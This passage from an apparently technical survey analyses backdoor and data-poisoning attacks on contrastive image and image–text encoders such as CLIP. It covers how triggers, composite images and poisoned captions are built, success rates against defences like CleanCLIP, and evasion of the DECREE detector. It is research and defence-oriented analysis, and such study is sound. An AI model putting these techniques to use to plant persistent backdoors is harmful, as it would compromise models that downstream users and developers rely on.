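L_text is the image-to-text half of the CLIP loss. It pairs the triggered image with a description of bananas and uses the other captions in the batch as negatives. The rest of the formula compares the triggered image with other images, where d₊ is its embedding distance to a real photograph of bananas and d₋ is its distance to an unaltered photograph from another class. Liang and colleagues set λ₂ and the margin m to 1, so this part reaches zero once d₊ is at least 1 less than d₋.

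The image comparison addresses the weakness of Bansal and colleagues' backdoor, which did not place the embeddings of triggered images near those of banana photographs. This closeness matters for a linear probe because the probe learns its classes from image embeddings.

Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP for ten epochs on 500,000 captioned images, of which 1,500 (0.3%) carried the patch and a banana caption. They chose these in equal numbers from images that the model nearly classified as bananas, images least like bananas, and random images.

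BadCLIP succeeded 98.8% of the time on ImageNet, little better than the 96.3% for an ordinary patch. After further training on 100,000 clean pairs, BadCLIP's success rate fell only to 92.5%, while the ordinary patch's fell to 64.5%. After fine-tuning with CleanCLIP, the defence that Bansal and colleagues proposed, the rates were 89.6% and 17.1%.

Both parts of the trigger loss helped the backdoor survive CleanCLIP. After that defence, a trigger optimised only against text succeeded 74.5% of the time, one optimised only against images 65.2%, and one optimised against both 87.6%. Choosing which images to poison added another two percentage points.

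With a linear probe on ImageNet, BadCLIP reached an attack success rate of 99.1%, while no other attack tested exceeded 0.2%. The later BadCLIP++ paper reported 76.0% for BadCLIP in the same kind of test, still far above the others.

An optimised patch might fool CLIP even without poisoned training, much as an earlier section described for triggers on image-only encoders. Liang and colleagues do not report the attack's success rate on the clean model in their main results, so it is unclear how much of the 98.8% comes from the patch alone.

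### BadCLIP++ tries to make the backdoor last

In *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), two of the same researchers tried to make the poisoned pairs look less suspicious and the backdoor survive more fine-tuning.

The attackers disguised the trigger as a small QR code to make the pairs less suspicious. They also stopped replacing captions and instead inserted a phrase about bananas at a random point in the original caption. The altered caption still describes the picture but gives the attack a weaker signal.

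In the first stage, the attacker freezes the model's weights and changes only the trigger and the poisoned data. The attacker optimises the trigger so that the embeddings of triggered images cluster tightly, the centre of the cluster is close to that of real banana photographs, and each embedding resembles that of a banana description. The attacker then selects captions one at a time to bring the average embedding of the altered captions as close as possible to that of banana descriptions.

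In the second stage, an attacker who controls training can add two terms to the CLIP loss. One, ALIGN, raises the cosine similarity between each triggered image and its altered caption. The other, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to the weights that matter most for clean inputs.

The table shows attack success rates as Liang and colleagues built up the method. Each row below the first adds one change to the row above.

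| Version | No defence | After ordinary fine-tuning | After CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 92.50% | 89.60% |
| Phrase inserted into original caption | 63.22% | 51.37% | 23.95% |
| Triggered images centred near real bananas | 84.30% | 81.83% | 55.08% |
| Triggered images clustered tightly | 91.82% | 89.61% | 66.23% |
| Captions selected | 98.92% | 93.41% | 81.13% |
| ALIGN | 99.99% | 97.34% | 99.98% |
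| EWC | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% |

An attacker who can only poison data could make every change up to and including caption selection. The attack with only those changes is less durable under CleanCLIP than BadCLIP was, at 81.1% compared with 89.6%. The near-perfect persistence comes from ALIGN, which requires control of the loss.

BadCLIP++ clusters triggered images tightly to stabilise the backdoor, whereas DRUPE spreads them out because a detector called DECREE looks for tight clusters. Both attacks mostly evade DECREE, but the results differ between the two papers even for BadEncoder. DECREE caught all of the BadEncoder encoders in the DRUPE experiments and only 20% in the BadCLIP++ experiments.

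### Can fine-tuning reinforce a backdoor?

Liang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the backdoor lasts. Let g_clean be the gradient of the CLIP loss on clean pairs, and g_bd the gradient of the same kind of loss on triggered pairs, where a low value means a strong backdoor. A defender who takes one fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η g_clean. The backdoor loss then changes by at most

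−η ⟨g_bd, g_clean⟩ + ½ κη² ‖g_clean‖²

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction. The number κ is an upper bound on how sharply the backdoor loss can curve.

The theorem gives conditions under which the inner product is not negative. The average triggered embedding must lie within a small distance ε of the target class's average embedding. The gap between that class and the others must also exceed ε multiplied by a factor that measures how unevenly changes in the weights move the embeddings. If the target class is bananas and the encoder represents triggered images much as it represents bananas, training it to handle real bananas better should not weaken the backdoor.

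For a positive inner product, the bound guarantees that the backdoor loss does not rise as long as

η ≤ 2⟨g_bd, g_clean⟩ / ( κ‖g_clean‖² )

The theorem also allows the inner product to be exactly zero. The curvature term then remains, and the backdoor may weaken at any learning rate.

The larger limitation is that the theorem covers only a single small step within a trust region, where the ALIGN loss is low and the backdoor loss is smooth. Liang and colleagues argue that ALIGN and EWC keep the weights in this region, but only the attacker trains with those terms. A defender who fine-tunes on clean data can choose a higher learning rate and take thousands of steps. The theorem therefore helps explain why gentle fine-tuning may fail to remove the backdoor, but it does not prove that the backdoor is permanent.

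The experiments are stronger evidence of persistence, though they also have exceptions. With 0.3% poison, BadCLIP++ succeeded 99.99% of the time on digital images, and clean accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 59.7% for the clean model. The attack still succeeded 96.3% of the time after CleanerCLIP, a later fine-tuning defence that had reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 1.6%. The paper's abstract reports a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, but the rates under CleanerCLIP and SafeCLIP were lower, at 96.3% and 0.37%. SafeCLIP acts during training and greatly reduces clean accuracy (see the section on defences).

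In a physical test, where printing, camera angle and partial obstruction can distort the trigger, BadCLIP++ succeeded 65.0% of the time, compared with 17.9% for an ordinary patch and 0% for BadCLIP's optimised patch. Liang and colleagues credit BadCLIP++'s black-and-white QR pattern, which keeps its structure better when printed or photographed.

### The access each attack assumes

The four attacks differ in what the attacker must control before the victim receives the model.

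| Attack | What the attacker alters | Data the attacker needs | Possible through data alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Encoder weights | Unlabelled images and at least one reference image | No |
| DRUPE | Encoder weights | Unlabelled images and usually three reference images | No |
| BadCLIP | Trigger and training pairs | Captioned images, including some of the target class | Yes |
| BadCLIP++ | Trigger, training pairs and, optionally, the loss | Captioned images, including some of the target class | Yes, without ALIGN and EWC |

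The poisoning rate has little meaning for BadEncoder and DRUPE, because the attacker can put the trigger on every image in the unlabelled set. BadCLIP's experiments also assume an attacker who trains and publishes the model. But BadCLIP leaves the CLIP loss unchanged, so the attacker could instead release the poisoned pairs and let victims train on them.

Liang and colleagues use the term "black-box" loosely for the data-only version of BadCLIP++. The attacker designs the trigger on OpenAI's released CLIP, and in the main experiments the victim's training starts from those same weights, whereas a real victim might use a different model.

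Their transfer tests are closer to that situation. They prepared the poisoned pairs with CLIP's ResNet-50 version, then trained other models on those pairs without the special loss terms. With a linear probe, the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on a vision-transformer version of CLIP. On three other image–text models, the rates were 78.9% for ALBEF, 86.1% for FLAVA and 76.9% for UniCL. An ordinary patch succeeded 0.05% of the time on the CLIP transformer and between 31% and 51% of the time on the other three.

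## How do composite images exploit random cropping?

In BadEncoder, the attacker writes a loss that pulls the representations of triggered images toward that of a reference image. A data-poisoning attacker can't choose the loss, but SimCLR and similar methods already pull together the representations of two random crops of the same image. The attacker can exploit this by placing two pictures side by side in one image. If one crop contains a panda with the trigger and the other contains a dog, the victim's training treats them as a positive pair.

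A composite image can give SimCLR a false pair, much as a false caption does for CLIP, but less reliably. The pair is false only when the random crops fall on different pictures, whereas CLIP pairs an image with its caption at every step.

### How often the crops separate

Crop size strongly affects the chance of getting the pair of crops the attacker needs. In a simple example, the attacker joins two square pictures with sides of length 1 left to right and puts a square trigger with sides of 0.2 in the centre of the right-hand picture. The victim then cuts two square crops of side s at random positions. The attacker needs one crop to lie inside the left-hand picture, which has probability (1 − s)/(2 − s), and the other to lie inside the right-hand picture and contain the whole trigger.

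| Crop side s | Crop lies inside the left picture | Crop lies inside the right picture with the whole trigger | The two crops form the false pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 29% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 17% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Small crops usually miss part of the trigger, and large ones straddle the border. Averaged over all crop sizes up to 1, only about 4.5% of draws produce the false pair. But the victim draws new crops every epoch, so one composite still produces about 13 false pairs in 300 epochs.

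### PoisonedEncoder: one photograph beside many references

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) uses composite images for targeted poisoning. Each poisoned image joins the photograph the attacker wants misclassified (e.g. a stop sign) to a reference image of the target class (e.g. a speed limit sign).

Liu and colleagues state the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the victim finds the encoder that minimises the contrastive loss on the poisoned data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison so that this encoder gives the photograph and the reference images a high cosine similarity. An exact solution would require the victim's data and loss, which the attacker doesn't have. Composites solve the problem approximately, because a victim who minimises the inner loss also raises the similarity the attacker wants.

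The experiments used SimCLR encoders trained on data that was 1% poisoned, with 50 reference images and ten trials per setting. The table shows how many trials ended with the attacker's chosen label. The Facemask task is to classify whether a person is wearing a mask, and the EuroSAT task is to classify satellite images into ten classes.

| Pre-training data | Composites | STL10 | Facemask | EuroSAT |
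|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1,000 | 7 | 10 | 4 |

The attack on Facemask succeeded in 7 of 10 trials when the full ImageNet was used as pre-training data. Ten trials are enough to show that the attack works, but too few to distinguish between similar success rates.

The attack works better when the two pictures are kept apart. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack from semi-supervised learning that blends the photograph with reference images, so that every crop contains a mixture of both. With CIFAR-10 and STL10, blending succeeded in 5 trials and composites in 8. The average similarity between the photograph and the references was 0.18 without an attack, 0.46 with blending and 0.69 with composites.

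The attack also needs a classifier that recognises the reference images, because placing a photograph near them in embedding space doesn't help the attacker if the classifier mislabels them. For most STL10 target classes, the attack succeeded in all nine trials, but it succeeded in only one for "dog" and five for "monkey". The classifier correctly labelled only about half of ordinary dog and monkey images, compared with 71.5% of all images.

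Liu and colleagues briefly describe a backdoor version, in which triggered pictures from other classes replace the single photograph. With 50 reference images of aeroplanes, 500 other pictures and a poisoning rate of 1%, the classifier labelled 96.5% of triggered STL10 images as aeroplanes.

Li and colleagues reported a much lower figure for PoisonedEncoder, about 11% on CIFAR-10, which is close to chance. They explained that the attack targets specific inputs and so does not generalise to every triggered image. That is true of the single-photograph version, which suggests they didn't test the backdoor version.

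### CorruptEncoder: an object and a trigger on scenery

If an attacker has only three reference images, the same three backgrounds recur in hundreds of composites, and the encoder may link the trigger to a patch of lawn instead of the dog standing on it. To avoid this, the CorruptEncoder attack from *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cuts the object out of its photograph, pastes it onto varied backgrounds and puts the trigger elsewhere in the same image.

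They then ask which arrangement most often yields the right crops. For crops of size s, let p₁(s) be the chance that a crop lies inside the object, and p₂(s) the chance that a crop contains the whole trigger without touching the object. The attacker maximises

p = average over s of p₁(s) · p₂(s)

Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack works best with the object in a corner and the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. For a side-by-side arrangement, the scene should be no taller than the object, since extra height only adds positions where a crop misses the object. A wider scene leaves more room for crops around the trigger but makes a crop inside the object less likely. Zhang and colleagues couldn't solve for the best width exactly, but they calculated numerically that it is about twice the object's width, and measured attack success also peaked there.

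The main experiments used MoCo v2 on 100 ImageNet classes, with 650 composites (0.5% of the data), three reference images and a 40 × 40 trigger. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs, each with one target class per downstream task.

| Attack | Same 100 classes | 100 other ImageNet classes | Pets | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 89.0% |
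| PoisonedEncoder | 76.7% | 53.2% | 45.8% | 44.4% |
| CTRL | 28.8% | 20.5% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Saha and colleagues' patch | 5.5% | 14.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| No attack | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

The margin over the patch attack may overstate CorruptEncoder's advantage, because 5.5% is near the bottom of the range that other teams report for the patch attack. The comparison with PoisonedEncoder is fairer in one respect, since both attacks had the same three reference images. PoisonedEncoder's success rate varied widely, at 61.0% for Komondors but 7.3% for Rottweilers, which is consistent with the concern about repeated backgrounds. CorruptEncoder reached 99.4% and 90.6% on the same breeds.

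The attack can still fail because training can move the representation of the reference object as well as that of the trigger. The two may then end up together outside the target class, which BadEncoder prevents with its L₁ term. A data-poisoning attacker can't add a term to the loss, so CorruptEncoder+ uses some of the poison for composites of a reference image and another picture of the same class, which pull the reference back toward its class. On Pets, using five extra pictures and 130 of the 650 composites for this purpose raised the attack success rate from 72.1% to 93.6%. Using 390 composites raised it only to 88.4%, presumably because too few were left to teach the encoder the trigger.

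Chen and colleagues re-tested CorruptEncoder+ for their Noisy Alignment paper and got much lower success rates, from 20.4% on BYOL to 55.1% on MoCo v2. Training length may explain part of the gap. In their runs, the success rate reached 60 to 80% within the first 50 to 100 epochs and then often fell. They measured it after 300 epochs, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained MoCo v2 for 200.

### Noisy Alignment: suppressing the panda

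Chen and colleagues argue that earlier data-poisoning attacks associate the trigger with the target class but don't account for the rest of the image. In their illustration, a classifier gives a photograph of a panda with the trigger added a 54% probability of being a panda and 32% of being a dog, the target class, so the trigger has an effect but not enough to change the prediction.

To make this precise, let u be the embedding of a reference image, scaled to length one, and v the embedding of a triggered image before scaling. Split v into a part along u and a remainder at right angles to it:

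v = αu + v⊥, where α = v·u

The cosine similarity between the two embeddings is then

cos(v, u) = α / √(α² + ‖v⊥‖²)

Its derivatives show the effect of changing each part while holding the other fixed:

- with respect to α: ‖v⊥‖² / (α² + ‖v⊥‖²)^(3/2), which is positive whenever there is a remainder
- with respect to ‖v⊥‖²: −α / (2(α² + ‖v⊥‖²)^(3/2)), which is negative whenever α is positive

The attacker can therefore raise the similarity by strengthening the part that points toward the dog or by shrinking everything else. With α = 0.3 and ‖v⊥‖ = 0.9, the cosine is 0.32. Doubling α or halving ‖v⊥‖ raises it to 0.55, because the cosine depends only on the ratio between the two. Chen and colleagues call the first effect reference alignment and the second, which shrinks the panda's contribution, noise compression.

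The split follows from the embedding having length one. Because α² + ‖v⊥‖² = 1, any loss that maximises the cosine both increases α and shrinks the remainder. In practice, the split matters for choosing which images to poison. In Saha and colleagues' attack, the trigger appears only on Rottweilers, so no poisoned image trains the encoder to ignore a panda. Noisy Alignment puts the trigger on ordinary pictures of other things, called shadow images, and places each one beside a reference image. The shadow images vary while the trigger stays the same, so an encoder can match all these pairs by responding to the trigger and ignoring what surrounds it.

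Before Noisy Alignment, the backdoor version of PoisonedEncoder had already placed triggered pictures from other classes beside reference images, and CorruptEncoder had put its trigger on varied scenery. Chen and colleagues mention PoisonedEncoder only as a targeted attack and leave it out of their comparison. They add the geometric account, a fuller analysis of the layout and much broader tests.

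Other attacks also appear to cause compression. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) re-tested six data-poisoning attacks, including all three composite attacks, and found that triggered images cluster together whatever they originally showed, even when the attack success rate is low. An attack can therefore suppress the panda and still fail if the cluster forms in the wrong place.

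### What the layout theorems maximise

The layout theorems give the arrangement most likely, across crop sizes, to produce two non-overlapping crops: one that lies inside the shadow picture and includes the whole trigger, and one that lies inside the reference picture. If the pictures themselves don't overlap, crops inside them can't either, but the paper still multiplies in non-overlap as a separate factor.

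The best arrangement places two pictures of equal size edge to edge, with no border and the trigger in the centre of the shadow picture, as in the worked example above. With a gap or margin, some crops would not properly include either picture. A trigger near an edge would fit inside fewer crops. Zhang and colleagues had reached nearly the same design for a cut-out object, finding the width numerically.

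The two crops must not share content because shared content would give the encoder an easier way to match them. If both contained part of the dog, for instance, the encoder could match them by the dog and learn nothing about the trigger.

PoisonedEncoder and Noisy Alignment both place the reference image at random above, below, left or right of the other picture, but only PoisonedEncoder did better with this variety. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with all four arrangements, compared with 4 to 6 with any single one. Noisy Alignment did better with a fixed arrangement, at 98.0 to 98.5%, than with a random one, at 84.8%. Chen and colleagues still kept the random choice because they expected it to generalise better. Variety may help PoisonedEncoder more because it has only one target photograph, whereas Noisy Alignment already uses hundreds of shadow pictures.

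### Results on ImageNet-100

Chen and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100, or about 650 images, with a 50 × 50 trigger. For an upper bound, they also tested oracle poisoning, in which the attacker has access to training and inserts a triggered picture and a reference picture into the batch as a positive pair. This attack doesn't depend on where the crops fall. The table gives attack success rates.

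| Attack | Attacker controls training? | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SimSiam | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues' patch | No | 50.9% | 70.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| CorruptEncoder+ | No | 55.1% | 20.4% | 26.1% | 42.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | No | 84.8% | 71.4% | 97.1% | 64.8% |
| Oracle poisoning | Yes | 97.3% | 98.5% | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| BadEncoder | Yes | 97.1% | 98.4% | 94.2% | 95.1% |

Noisy Alignment beats the plain patch by a wide margin with SimSiam but by only 1.2 points with BYOL. With SimCLR, it remains 33 points below oracle poisoning. Since both attacks pair the same kinds of picture, wasted crops plausibly explain that gap, but they don't explain why there is no gap with SimSiam, where Noisy Alignment slightly exceeds oracle poisoning. The oracle "upper bound" is therefore a strong benchmark rather than a mathematical limit. On CIFAR-10, with 2,500 composites, Noisy Alignment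 succeeded 72.6 to 85.6% of the time and beat oracle poisoning on three of the four methods.

The comparison with CorruptEncoder+ is uneven. Noisy Alignment had as many reference images as poisoned images, about 650, while CorruptEncoder+ used the handful published with it. On CIFAR-10, Noisy Alignment kept improving until it had about 1,000 reference images, so part of its lead may come from having more of them.

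The attack's success rate also depended heavily on trigger size. With MoCo v2, it was 0.2% for a 10 × 10 patch, 53.4% for 30 × 30 and 98.7% for 100 × 100. The rate still exceeded 50% when the poison made up only 0.2% of the data. One SimSiam encoder could also hold four backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class, with an overall success rate of 92.7%.

In Dai and colleagues' re-test, Noisy Alignment worked across datasets and training methods, while PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder depended heavily on the downstream task. This supports the claim that Noisy Alignment is the more general attack. Zhang and colleagues had reported steadier results for CorruptEncoder, with success rates of 89.9 to 91.6% on three tasks that shared a target class.

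### CLIP and SigLIP

In CLIP, the attacker supplies the image-caption pairs and needs no composites. Chen and colleagues adapt Noisy Alignment by pairing triggered images from outside the target class with captions such as "a photo of a dog", so the caption replaces the reference image. They poisoned 250 of 50,000 captioned images, or 0.5%, although the paper gives 0.05%. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 87.1% when the images with those captions came from the target class.

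This is essentially the false-caption backdoor of Carlini and Terzis, and the comparison resembles the one Bansal and colleagues made between false and true captions. It supports the compression argument, because a triggered panda captioned "dog" trains the encoder to ignore the panda, while a triggered dog does not. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on a released CLIP model after fine-tuning and 99.0% of the time on a released SigLIP model. It succeeded 93.1% of the time on a CLIP model trained from scratch, though that model's clean accuracy was only 16.2%.

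Composites lose their advantage over a plain patch when the target is CLIP. When Chen and colleagues tested poison designed for image-only training on CLIP, the plain patch succeeded 99.9% of the time and the composites 91.3%. CLIP does not match two crops of an image with each other, so separating the contents of a composite achieves little.

Zhang and colleagues' extension of CorruptEncoder addresses a different weakness: a false caption may link the trigger to a word the model has barely learned. Half of the poisoned data pairs triggered scenes with captions that name the target class, and the other half pairs pictures of the target object with the same kind of caption. The text then links the trigger to the object.

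They tested this on 500,000 captioned images with 0.1% poison, using a linear probe. For street signs, false captions alone already succeeded 94% of the time, and the bridge raised this to 97.7%. For three classes that were rare in the captions, the bridge made the difference between a failed attack and a working one:

| Target class | False captions alone | With the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 0% | 57.0% |
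| Komondor | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet | 0.1% | 89.0% |

### Does the attack depend on separate crops?

If separate crops drive these attacks, preventing separation should stop them. All three teams tried training without random cropping.

| Attack | Success with cropping | Success without | Accuracy with cropping | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder (CIFAR-10, STL10) | 80% | 10% | 71.5% | 39.1% |
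| CorruptEncoder | 89.9% | 2.0% | 61.2% | 31.1% |
| Noisy Alignment | 82.3% | 0.9% | 66.1% | 36.1% |

Chen and colleagues also kept random cropping but required each crop to cover at least 80% of the image. No such crop can fit inside one half of a composite, so every view contains parts of both pictures. The attack's success rate fell to 0.5%, and accuracy fell from 66.1% to 42.9%.

These results fit the explanation but don't rule out another, because the encoders became much worse. An encoder that struggles to recognise dogs may also fail to associate a trigger with them, as with the Jigsaw and RotNet encoders discussed earlier.

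Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test, which they call localised cropping. The victim takes the first crop as usual, enlarges that region, and takes the second crop from within the enlarged region. Crops can still be small, but the two can no longer come from opposite sides of the image. When the region was enlarged by 20%, CorruptEncoder's success rate fell from 89.9% to 0.9%, which is no higher than for a clean encoder, while accuracy fell only from 61.2% to 56.3%. The success rate rose again as the crops were allowed to be farther apart, reaching 17.1% when the region was enlarged by 30% and 84.1% at 50%. When they kept ordinary cropping but removed all the other distortions, the attack still succeeded 69.3% of the time.

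Saha and colleagues' finding that a trigger in only one view makes a weak attack does not contradict this, because both views in their test showed the Rottweiler. The results suggest two routes to a backdoor. Saha and colleagues' patch becomes part of the target class by appearing alongside it in both views, and Zhou and colleagues' 2026 attack on clustering still relies on triggers that persist across views. Composites instead link the trigger in one view to the target class in the other. A composite could in principle use both routes, since some crops contain both the object and the trigger. Localised cropping still allows such crops, but CorruptEncoder failed against it, so the shared-view route seems to add little to that attack.

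Zhang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, report cropping tests only for their own attacks. A direct comparison would apply localised cropping to Saha and colleagues' patch as well. If the two routes are separate, the patch attack should still work, because two neighbouring crops can both contain the patch.

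## Do negative pairs help or hinder the attacker?

The attacks described so far use positive pairs to pull a triggered image toward the target class. SimCLR and CLIP also push each item away from the rest of its batch, which can help or hinder an attack. In CLIP, this push helps by moving a falsely captioned image away from its true description. In the cat example, the push away from "cat" was nearly as strong as the pull toward "banana". The push hinders the attack when two poisoned examples land in the same batch, because the loss treats them as unrelated and separates them when the attacker wants them close together.

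In theory, negative pairs hinder the attacker slightly, but experiments have not clearly shown this. Attackers also don't need the help that negative pairs give, since backdoors succeed against methods without them.

### When two poisoned pairs share a batch

CLIP compares images with captions, so its collisions come from repeated captions. If the cat photograph captioned "banana" shares a batch with another triggered photograph that has the same caption, the second "banana" caption counts as a negative for the cat photograph. The table repeats the earlier calculation with this caption added (τ = 0.1).

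| Similarity to "banana" | Pull from own caption | Push from the other "banana" | Net pull | Net pull without the collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (early in training) | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 (later) | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

If all the "banana" captions in a batch have the same embedding, the net pull toward it is (1 − P)/τ, where P is their combined softmax probability. Since P cannot exceed 1, having several of these captions in one batch can weaken the pull but not reverse it.

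If the captions differ, the loss also rewards the encoder for distinguishing the two triggered photographs. This requires it to retain information about each photograph, whereas the attacker wants it to respond only to the trigger.

The same formula applies to SimCLR, with triggered views in place of captions. Clean images of the target class are negatives there too. A batch of 512 images from CIFAR-10 contains about 51 trucks, so the loss pushes a triggered truck away from the other 50 or so, whether or not they carry the trigger.

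### How often poisoned examples meet

The following estimate is a calculation, not an experimental result. With a poisoning rate r and a batch of N examples, the average number of poisoned examples per batch is m = rN. If the batches are random, the number in any one batch roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so

- the chance that a batch holds two or more is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m)
- the chance that a given poisoned example shares its batch with another is 1 − e^(−m)

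| Poisoning rate | Batch size | Average per batch | Batches with two or more | Poisoned examples that meet another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 32,768 | 3.3 | 84% | 96% |
| 0.5% | 256 | 1.3 | 37% | 72% |
| 1% | 512 | 5.1 | 96% | 99% |

The first row matches the backdoor experiments of Carlini and Terzis, where collisions were rare. The second row has the same poisoning rate but the batch size OpenAI used for CLIP, so almost every poisoned example shares a batch with another. Small experiments on CLIP therefore provide little evidence about collisions in full-scale training.

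Frequent collisions need not defeat the attack, because the trigger still separates poisoned examples from all the clean ones. An encoder that could detect nothing about a false pair would have to guess among all N captions in the batch, for a loss of log N. Detecting the trigger alone narrows the guess to the captions of the k poisoned examples, which lowers the loss to log k.

At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a poisoned example in a batch of 1,024 is usually the only one, so the trigger reduces its loss from 6.9 to 0. In a batch of 32,768, there are 3.3 other poisoned examples on average, and the loss falls from 10.4 to about 1.5. The reduction is greater in the larger batch (8.9 versus 6.9), even though the trigger cannot distinguish the poisoned examples from one another. As batches grow, the reduction levels off at log(1/r), where r is the poisoning rate, which is 9.2 in this case.

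Carlini and Terzis came close to testing this when they kept 300 poisoned images and reduced the dataset from 3 million pairs to 50,000, which raised the average number of poisoned images per batch from 0.1 to 6.1. Collisions should make triggered images less similar to one another, but the backdoor z-score, which measures that similarity, hardly changed. The smaller dataset also contained fewer true pairs to counteract the false ones, which may have hidden some of the collisions' effect.

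Bansal and colleagues found that attack success kept rising as they added poisoned pairs, but their batches of 128 were too small to test collisions. Even with 1,500 poisoned pairs, only about 6% of poisoned examples would have shared a batch with another.

### Choosing images that resemble each other

If repulsion between poisoned images were the attacker's main problem, poisoning dissimilar images would make sense, because the loss pushes hardest on the closest negatives and dissimilar images start far apart.

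Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?*, found that the opposite works better. Their attacker has a copy of an unlabelled dataset and cannot tell which images belong to which class. The attacker runs the images through a ready-made encoder f and scores each image x by

Σ f(x)·f(x⁺) − Σ f(x)·f(x′)

The first sum runs over the M images most similar to x, and the second over the M most similar images outside that group. The attacker then puts the trigger on the group with the highest score, whose members resemble each other and differ from everything else.

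This selection outperformed random selection by a wide margin. On CIFAR-10 it also beat versions that used only one of the two sums. Wang and colleagues explain the result through mutual information. The encoder learns a trigger more easily if the trigger carries a lot of information about the rest of the image, as it does when it appears on only one kind of image. Similar images usually belong to one class, so the encoder associates the trigger with that class. This advantage evidently outweighs any extra repulsion between the poisoned images.

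### BLTO: rehearsing against a simulated victim

Sun and colleagues take the repulsion more seriously. They argue that fixed triggers, such as patches and ripples, do poorly partly because contrastive training spreads triggered images apart, and partly because cropping and other distortions damage the trigger. Their attack, BLTO (Bi-Level Trigger Optimization), uses the trigger generator described earlier. It chooses the generator's weights ψ to maximise

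average of s( f_θ(t₁(g_ψ(x))), f_θ(t₂(x_r)) )

subject to θ being the weights that minimise the contrastive loss on the poisoned data. Here g_ψ(x) is an ordinary image with the trigger added, x_r is a reference image of the target class, t₁ and t₂ are random distortions, and s is cosine similarity.

The attacker alternates between two loops:

- **Inner loop.** The generator adds its trigger to the reference images. A surrogate encoder, which stands in for the victim's, then trains for some steps on these images and the clean data.
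- **Outer loop.** The attacker holds the surrogate fixed and adjusts the generator so that triggered images of any class move closer to the reference images.

The attacker regularly restarts the surrogate from fresh weights so that the search does not get stuck on a poor solution. The generator may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

With 1% of ImageNet-100 poisoned, Sun and colleagues report success rates of 96.5% on SimCLR, 99.8% on BYOL and 98.6% on SimSiam. CTRL reached 36 to 47% in the same tests. On CIFAR-10, removing the inner loop lowered the success rate from 91.3% to 72.0% on SimCLR and from 84.6% to 17.4% on SimSiam. Without the outer loop, the success rate was close to chance.

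To test whether BLTO withstands the repulsion between negative pairs, Sun and colleagues tracked alignment and uniformity losses on the triggered images while SimCLR trained on poisoned CIFAR-10. BLTO had a lower alignment loss than the patch trigger and CTRL, so the two views of each triggered image matched more closely. Its uniformity loss was clearly higher, so the triggered images stayed bunched together. Sun and colleagues conclude that a successful attack needs both closely matched views and tightly grouped triggered images. They suggest that BLTO's triggered images are repelled less because the generator adapts the trigger to each image.

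The curves show that the triggered images stay together, but not why. Any successful backdoor gathers triggered images near the target class, which alone raises their uniformity loss. The curves also looked similar for BYOL and SimSiam, which have no negative pairs to push the images apart.

Training the surrogate with negative pairs made no visible difference to the attack on SimCLR, which uses them. By default the surrogate is trained with SimSiam, so the inner loop contains no negative pairs either. The resulting triggers succeeded 91.3% of the time against SimCLR, compared with 91.5% when the surrogate was also trained with SimCLR.

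### Batch size and temperature

Sun and colleagues also varied the victim's SimCLR settings on CIFAR-10, with 1% poison and "truck" as the target class. The per-batch averages below come from the Poisson estimate.

| Batch size | Average poisoned images per batch | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.6 | 90.9% | 86.1% |
| 512 | 5.1 | 91.3% | 90.1% |
| 1,024 | 10.2 | 89.4% | 90.9% |

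Quadrupling the number of poisoned images per batch made almost no difference. However, even the smallest batches usually contained several poisoned images, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of adding more collisions, not of having any at all.

Temperature should matter too, because a low temperature concentrates the repulsion on the nearest negatives, and for a triggered image these are likely to include other triggered images. In the paper's temperature table, the attack's success rate rises with temperature from 10.2% to 81.9%. However, the paper appears to have swapped these results with a neighbouring table on MoCo, since one entry in the MoCo table is identical to the default SimCLR run. With the tables switched back, the success rate still rises with temperature, from 90.9% at τ = 0.1 to 91.3% at 0.2, 95.5% at 0.5 and 96.8% at 0.8.

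The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is only about six points in the corrected reading. The encoder trained at τ = 0.1 was also less accurate on clean images (85.4%, compared with about 90% for the others).

### How much of BLTO is a backdoor?

Chen and colleagues challenged BLTO's results on different grounds. They found that clean encoders already assign 80 to 90% of its triggered images to the target class on CIFAR-10. A trigger that fools an untampered model is an adversarial example, and the attacker would not need to poison anything to use it. An illustration in the BLTO paper is consistent with this, since the generator's faint pattern resembled tentacles when the target class was "nautilus".

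Sun and colleagues list success rates of about 10% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10, which is what chance would give with ten classes. They do not say which trigger, if any, the test images carried. If the images had none, the two papers do not contradict each other.

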